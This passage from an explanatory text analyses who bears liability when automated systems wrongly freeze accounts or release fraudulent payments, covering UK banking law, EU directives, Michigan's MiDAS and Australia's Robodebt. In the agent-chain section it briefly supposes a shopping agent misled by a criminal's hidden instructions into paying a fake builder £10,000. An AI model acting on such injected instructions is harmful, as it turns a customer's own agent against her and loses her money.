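| Against the bank, for breach of contract | The bank broke its terms and could have foreseen his loss | The terms allow a freeze on reasonable suspicion |
| Against the bank, for negligence | The bank owed him a duty of care and was careless | Courts rarely award purely financial loss |
| Against the bank, for breach of a regulatory duty | The bank broke a rule that customers can sue over | Customers can't sue over the most relevant duty |
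| Against the provider, for breach of contract | The provider's contract gives him rights | The contract is between the provider and the bank |
| Against the provider, for a defective product | A defect caused an injury or damaged his property | He lost only money |
| Against the analyst | The analyst personally took on a duty to him | The analyst was acting for the bank |

Breach of contract is the most promising of these. A bank has to carry out its customers' valid instructions, but its terms usually let it stop payments when it reasonably suspects fraud. The decorator could argue that large deposits from new clients are normal in his trade. He may have a stronger case about the length of the freeze. If he sent the bank his invoices on the second day and nobody read them until the ninth, a suspicion that was reasonable at first may have stopped being reasonable. He also has to show that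 the bank could have foreseen the lost job, which is easier if it knew he ran his business from the account.

The bank has a stronger defence if it suspected money laundering, because moving the money could then be a crime. In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million after the bank delayed his payments. He lost in 2012, after HSBC proved that its staff had genuinely suspected money laundering. It is less clear how this defence would apply if software froze an account before anyone had looked at it, since the bank would have trouble naming an employee who had the suspicion.

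A negligence claim adds little, because the contract already sets out what the bank owes him. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to work towards good outcomes for customers. Customers can't sue over a breach of that duty, but they can sue over some older rules, including one that requires banks to provide a prompt, efficient and fair service. If the freeze was an unlawful automated decision, he could also claim compensation for financial loss and distress under data protection law.

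In practice, he would do better to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. It is free, it decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and it can award more than £400,000. He would have to prove only that the bank had treated him unfairly, not that the model was defective.

The analyst is the least useful person to sue, because employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness at work and the bank has more money. This reasoning would not cover an analyst who deliberately helped a criminal.

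If the bank compensates the decorator, it can try to recover the money from the provider, but whether it succeeds depends on what the provider promised. A contract that promises only that the software will be available 99.9% of the time doesn't help the bank if the software was running when it froze the wrong accounts.

### When the bank releases a fraudulent payment

The kitchen customer is in a much better position if the bank wrongly releases her £10,000. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The main exception is for customers who were grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund. Before this requirement took effect, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that a bank has no general duty to question clear instructions from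 a customer who has been tricked in this way.

She can therefore get her money back without proving that the fraud system, the analyst or the bank did anything wrong. The decorator has no equivalent scheme. This difference gives banks a financial reason to hold too many payments.

In the earlier example, a bank put the cost of a wrong hold at £500 and the cost of a wrong release at £10,000, so it held payments with a chance of fraud above 4.8%. Suppose those figures include everyone's losses, but the bank itself pays only £5,000 for a wrong release and an average of £50 for a wrong hold, because few customers complain. The cut-off that minimises the bank's own costs is then £50 / (£50 + £5,000), or about 1%. The bank would hold many payments that it should release, and its customers would bear most of the cost.

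### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a later update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new rules.

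The new directive covers software, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A bank can also be a manufacturer if it builds a fraud system for its own use or substantially modifies one it bought. A company that sells software for calculating scores is clearly covered, but one that sells only the scores might argue that it supplies information, which is not a product under the directive.

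The directive would not help the decorator even if his bank were in the EU. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. According to its introduction, "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" don't by themselves create liability under the directive. That rules out most claims for wrongly frozen accounts, refused loans and cut credit limits.

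Financial losses count if they result from a kind of harm the directive covers. If the freeze made the decorator clinically depressed, he could in principle claim the income he lost through illness, but not the £4,000 job he lost because he couldn't buy materials. He would also have to show that the fraud system was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a court might doubt that a wrong fraud score is a safety defect.

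The directive is more useful for security software. If a home computer's security program wrongly identifies a folder of family photographs as malicious and deletes it, the owner could claim the cost of recovering the photographs. A photographer who lost clients' wedding pictures in the same way could not, because those files were for work.

For the harm it does cover, the directive solves several problems that claimants face with AI:

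- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant has to show only that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
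- If several companies are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.
- A company can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person.

Matthias argues that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. The rule on unexpected behaviour addresses this problem in law by making the manufacturer liable whether or not anyone deserves blame. But the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

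### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have covered some of the financial losses that the first leaves out. It dealt with claims based on fault and left national law to decide which kinds of loss count. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output, so the claimant would not have had to trace that link through the software.

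In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. An applicant wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring system therefore has to rely on data protection law, discrimination law and each country's ordinary rules on compensation.

The withdrawal made less difference to the decorator, because the EU's AI Act doesn't class fraud detection as high-risk, so the proposed disclosure rule would not have applied to his freeze. He would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault.

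### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to handle benefit claims and detect fraud. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state's finances were poor after the 2008 crisis, and that auditors had found the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

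When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Certain multiple-choice answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply. The system could therefore find that someone had committed fraud because they had moved house and never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS also used "income spreading", which divided a person's earnings evenly over a period, so a person who earned $6,000 in the first half of a three-month period and then lost their job could appear to have been working while they claimed benefits.

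People whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud lost wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt or lost their homes. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a 2017 legal agreement made that change binding.

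The best figures on its mistakes are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed:

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

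The table doesn't show whether the investigators prevented many mistakes, because MiDAS didn't refer cases to them at random. The cases they received may have had better evidence from the start. Even with an investigator, almost half the findings were wrong, so a person's involvement was not enough to make an accusation of fraud reliable.

In most of the reversed cases, people had still received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The state could fairly ask them for repayment, but not punish them for fraud. The agency reviewed its own decisions, and it left out cases that people had already appealed.

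For MiDAS findings made by computer alone, 85% is a better error rate than the 93% many accounts give, because it comes from a later review that covered more cases. The 93% figure comes from an earlier review, in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

### Who paid in Michigan

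After the review, the state began refunding more than $20.8 million. In a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, people sued the agency in 2015 for taking their money without a fair process. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could claim damages, and that October the Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced that the state had agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the state also acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

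About 3,000 people shared the settlement, an average of less than $7,000 each before legal fees. According to Carr, around 40,000 people had been wrongly accused. Michigan Public (2022) reported that many of them were ineligible because of when the state had first taken money from them.

Another group of claimants sued three companies and nineteen members of the agency's staff for violating their constitutional rights. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* contains a 2021 ruling on two of the companies. CSG had managed the project and recommended income spreading, and FAST had built and configured the system. Both companies argued that the agency had made the final decisions.

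The judge refused to dismiss the claims against them, but did not decide whether the companies were liable. The state had hired CSG for its expertise, so it was foreseeable that the agency would follow CSG's recommendations. FAST had promised that its system would comply with the law, and could not avoid liability by arguing that it had followed the state's instructions. The judge also rejected FAST's argument that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue, quoting an earlier ruling that "MiDAS did not create itself".

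The judge dismissed the claims against three managers who worked mainly on collecting debts and had not designed the faulty process. The two remaining officials were Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from 2014 and eventually turned off the automatic findings, and Stephen Geskey, who had led the policy team. Geskey testified that he had advised against the rules that produced the fraud findings, but that the agency ignored him.

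In June 2023 an appeals court ruled that both officials had immunity (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). American officials are generally immune from such claims unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The court noted that the agency had sent the four remaining claimants notices and given them a chance to appeal before it took any money. No earlier case clearly showed that this was unlawful. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

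This kind of immunity is likely to protect the first official to use a new kind of system from liability, because no court has ruled on anything like it. An organisation that pays damages can also pass the cost on, in this case to taxpayers, including the people it had wrongly accused.

### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

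Suppose a cleaner earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. (The benefit rules here are simplified.) She reports her income correctly. Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the scheme concludes that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight:

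false debt = 13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

The tax record is accurate and the arithmetic is correct, but the cleaner owes nothing. A better model or more accurate data would not have fixed this, because annual income can't show how much someone earned in a particular fortnight.

Before the scheme, staff looked into discrepancies and could ask employers for details. Robodebt shifted this work to the people receiving benefits, who had to find payslips that could be several years old. If they didn't respond, the averaged figure stood. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

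In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one woman's debt was unlawful because it relied on averaging. It later agreed to refund about A$751 million to some 381,000 people. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge who approved the settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

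A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, who led it, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not comply with the law. The report found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

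The Commission's evidence led to higher compensation. Lawyers for the victims appealed against the earlier settlement and argued that officials had knowingly acted unlawfully, a more serious allegation than carelessness. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the first settlement. Documents showing what officials knew therefore helped the victims get much more money, which may also tempt organisations not to keep such documents.

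Individuals were criticized but did not have to pay the compensation. In September 2024 an inquiry into the conduct of public servants found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct, but it named only two, the former department heads Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Holmes had put recommendations for possible legal action against individuals in a sealed chapter and referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption commission. The commission at first declined to investigate, then reversed its decision in February 2025.

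Victims in Michigan could sue contractors, whereas the Australian government did most of the work on Robodebt itself. Robodebt's victims were more successful at getting refunds, perhaps because the government had conceded that the method itself was unlawful. In Michigan, the agency had to review each finding, and many people had received money they weren't entitled to.

### Liability in a chain of AI agents

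The victims in Michigan and Australia knew which agency had taken their money, but with AI agents it may be hard to tell whose system made the mistake. Suppose the kitchen customer asks a shopping agent to find a builder and pay the deposit. The agent runs on one company's model and another company's software. It negotiates with an agent that claims to represent a builder, but the builder doesn't exist. The shopping agent then asks her bank to send £10,000, and the bank's own fraud system approves the payment.

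She would have to work out whether her agent misunderstood her, the model was faulty, a criminal misled the agent with hidden instructions, or the bank missed an obvious scam. Each company could blame the others, and each would hold some of the evidence.

UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a submission from the trade body for British banks, lists liability among the areas where firms most need clarity. A fault in one agent can spread to others, which makes its source hard to find. UK Finance also asks whether letting an agent pay could count as gross negligence under the refund scheme for scams, in which case the customer might lose her right to a refund.

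American law has a similar problem with the word "authorised". Foveal Risk Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, a consultant's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, points out that giving an agent general permission to spend is not the same as approving a particular payment. Current rules don't specify who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment the customer didn't authorise. Foveal Risk Advisory recommends that firms keep records of exactly what the customer allowed. A record that says "spend up to £2,000 on a deposit" would clearly show that the £10,000 payment was outside the customer's permission, but one that says only "book a good builder" would do little to show whether she had allowed it.

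Regulators hold firms responsible for their own agents, but the company behind a customer's shopping agent may not be regulated. According to Albu, the Financial Conduct Authority has warned that some agent products may need its authorisation from the start, while others may need it later as they develop. A customer can usually take a complaint to the ombudsman only if the firm is regulated.

Banks might try to assign liability for AI agents in their terms and conditions. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for AI agents, including whether lenders were treating people unfairly. A term that made the customer responsible for everything her agent does would be simple, but it would put the loss on the person least able to test the agent. A term that made her responsible only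 when she had ignored a clear warning would be easier to defend.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract between a bank and an AI provider often limits what the provider pays, for example to one year's fees. Suppose the fees are £200,000 and a faulty update causes £3 million of losses. The bank can recover at most £200,000 and bears the other £2.8 million. Once losses pass the cap, the contract gives the provider no further financial reason to reduce them.

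A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap. But UK Finance reports that firms may struggle to influence contracts with big technology companies, and that suppliers may not provide enough documentation for a bank to check their systems. The bank would then be liable for a product it can't inspect properly, and it couldn't recover much money from the supplier. It could limit the product to small or reversible actions in response.

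The Product Liability Directive bans such limits only when they are used against the injured person. A provider and a bank can still agree how to divide the cost, and most of the bank's losses would be purely financial anyway.

Insurance can cover part of the gap. A bank may already have policies for professional mistakes, cyberattacks and claims against its directors, but these may not mention AI, so the bank and its insurer could disagree about what the policies cover. Some insurers now exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers have started selling policies specifically for AI mistakes.

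The main difficulty for insurers is that many losses can occur at once. One driver's crash doesn't make other drivers crash, so a car insurer can predict its total claims fairly well. If 50 banks use the same model and an update makes it freeze honest customers' accounts, all 50 may claim in the same week. Insurers will probably set low payout limits, at least until they have more data.

### How liability rules affect approval thresholds

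Liability rules change how much a wrong action costs the bank, and therefore how often human review is worth the expense. The basic approval rule compares the cost of a review with the cost of an error, but a bank acting only in its own financial interest will count only the part of the error's cost that it has to pay.

If a careful review of a proposed freeze costs £20 and always catches a mistake, a bank that counted the decorator's whole £4,200 loss would require approval unless the system gave the freeze more than a 99.5% chance of being correct (1 − 20/4,200). The table shows what happens when the bank counts only the share of the loss it expects to pay. The shares are invented and reflect how many customers claim and win.

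| Liability rule | Average cost of a wrong freeze to the bank | Approval needed below |
|---|---|---|
| Customers must prove fault, and 10% succeed | £420 | 95.2% |
| The bank must disprove fault, and 25% of customers succeed | £1,050 | 98.1% |
| The bank is strictly liable, and 60% of customers claim | £2,520 | 99.2% |
| The same, but the provider pays half | £1,260 | 98.4% |
| The same as strict liability, but insurance pays all but the first £100 | £60 | 66.7% |

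Strict liability means that the bank pays for a wrong freeze even if it took reasonable care. This gives it the strongest reason to review freezes, and the customer doesn't have to investigate the software. It also lets the bank choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, which may be a better model or faster appeals instead of more reviewers. However, a bank might stop serving customers whose payments are hard to assess, such as the self-employed. A bank that is strictly liable for wrong freezes but not for fraud might also freeze too few accounts, so wrong freezes and missed fraud need comparable rules.

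Reversing the burden of proof is a milder change. The bank would have to show that it took reasonable care, which would give it a good reason to keep records and test its reviewers. But it might also add approvals mainly to create evidence of care. If a court accepts a signature as proof of care, a 25-second approval protects the bank without helping the decorator. Courts would need to ask how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

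Shared liability gives the provider a reason to improve the model, which the bank can't do itself, but it reduces the bank's own incentive, as the table shows. Fixed shares are also crude, because the provider may be entirely at fault in one case and the bank in another. A better rule would make the bank pay the customer in full and then let it recover money from the provider according to fault. This would work only if contracts couldn't cap the provider's share at a trivial amount.

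Compulsory insurance ensures money to pay victims, which matters most when the deployer is a small company that could go bankrupt. But by itself, it weakens the deployer's incentive to review recommendations. In the table, a bank with cheap, unconditional insurance would let the system freeze accounts at only 67% confidence. Insurers can restore the incentive by charging more after each wrong freeze, or by requiring tests and limits before they offer cover.

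Some European bodies have supported stricter rules. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The proposal would have covered up to €1 million for some serious non-physical harm that led to proven financial loss. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, supported no-fault liability for AI in January 2023, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The directive the EU adopted imposes strict liability for defective software but does not cover purely financial loss.

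UK Finance wants regulators to work out with the industry how existing rules apply, and warns against issuing new guidance too early. This caution is reasonable for chains of agents, where nobody yet knows which failures will be common. It is less convincing for ordinary cases where a bank wrongly freezes an account, because banks have frozen accounts for decades and the gap in compensation is easy to see.

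A modest first step would be a fixed payment for each day of a wrongful freeze. At £50 a day, the decorator would get £450 for his nine days without proving fault, and could still claim the rest of his much larger loss through the ombudsman. The daily payment would give the bank a reason to review his invoices sooner, such as on the second day. If the bank had to pay automatically, the money would also reach customers who never complain.
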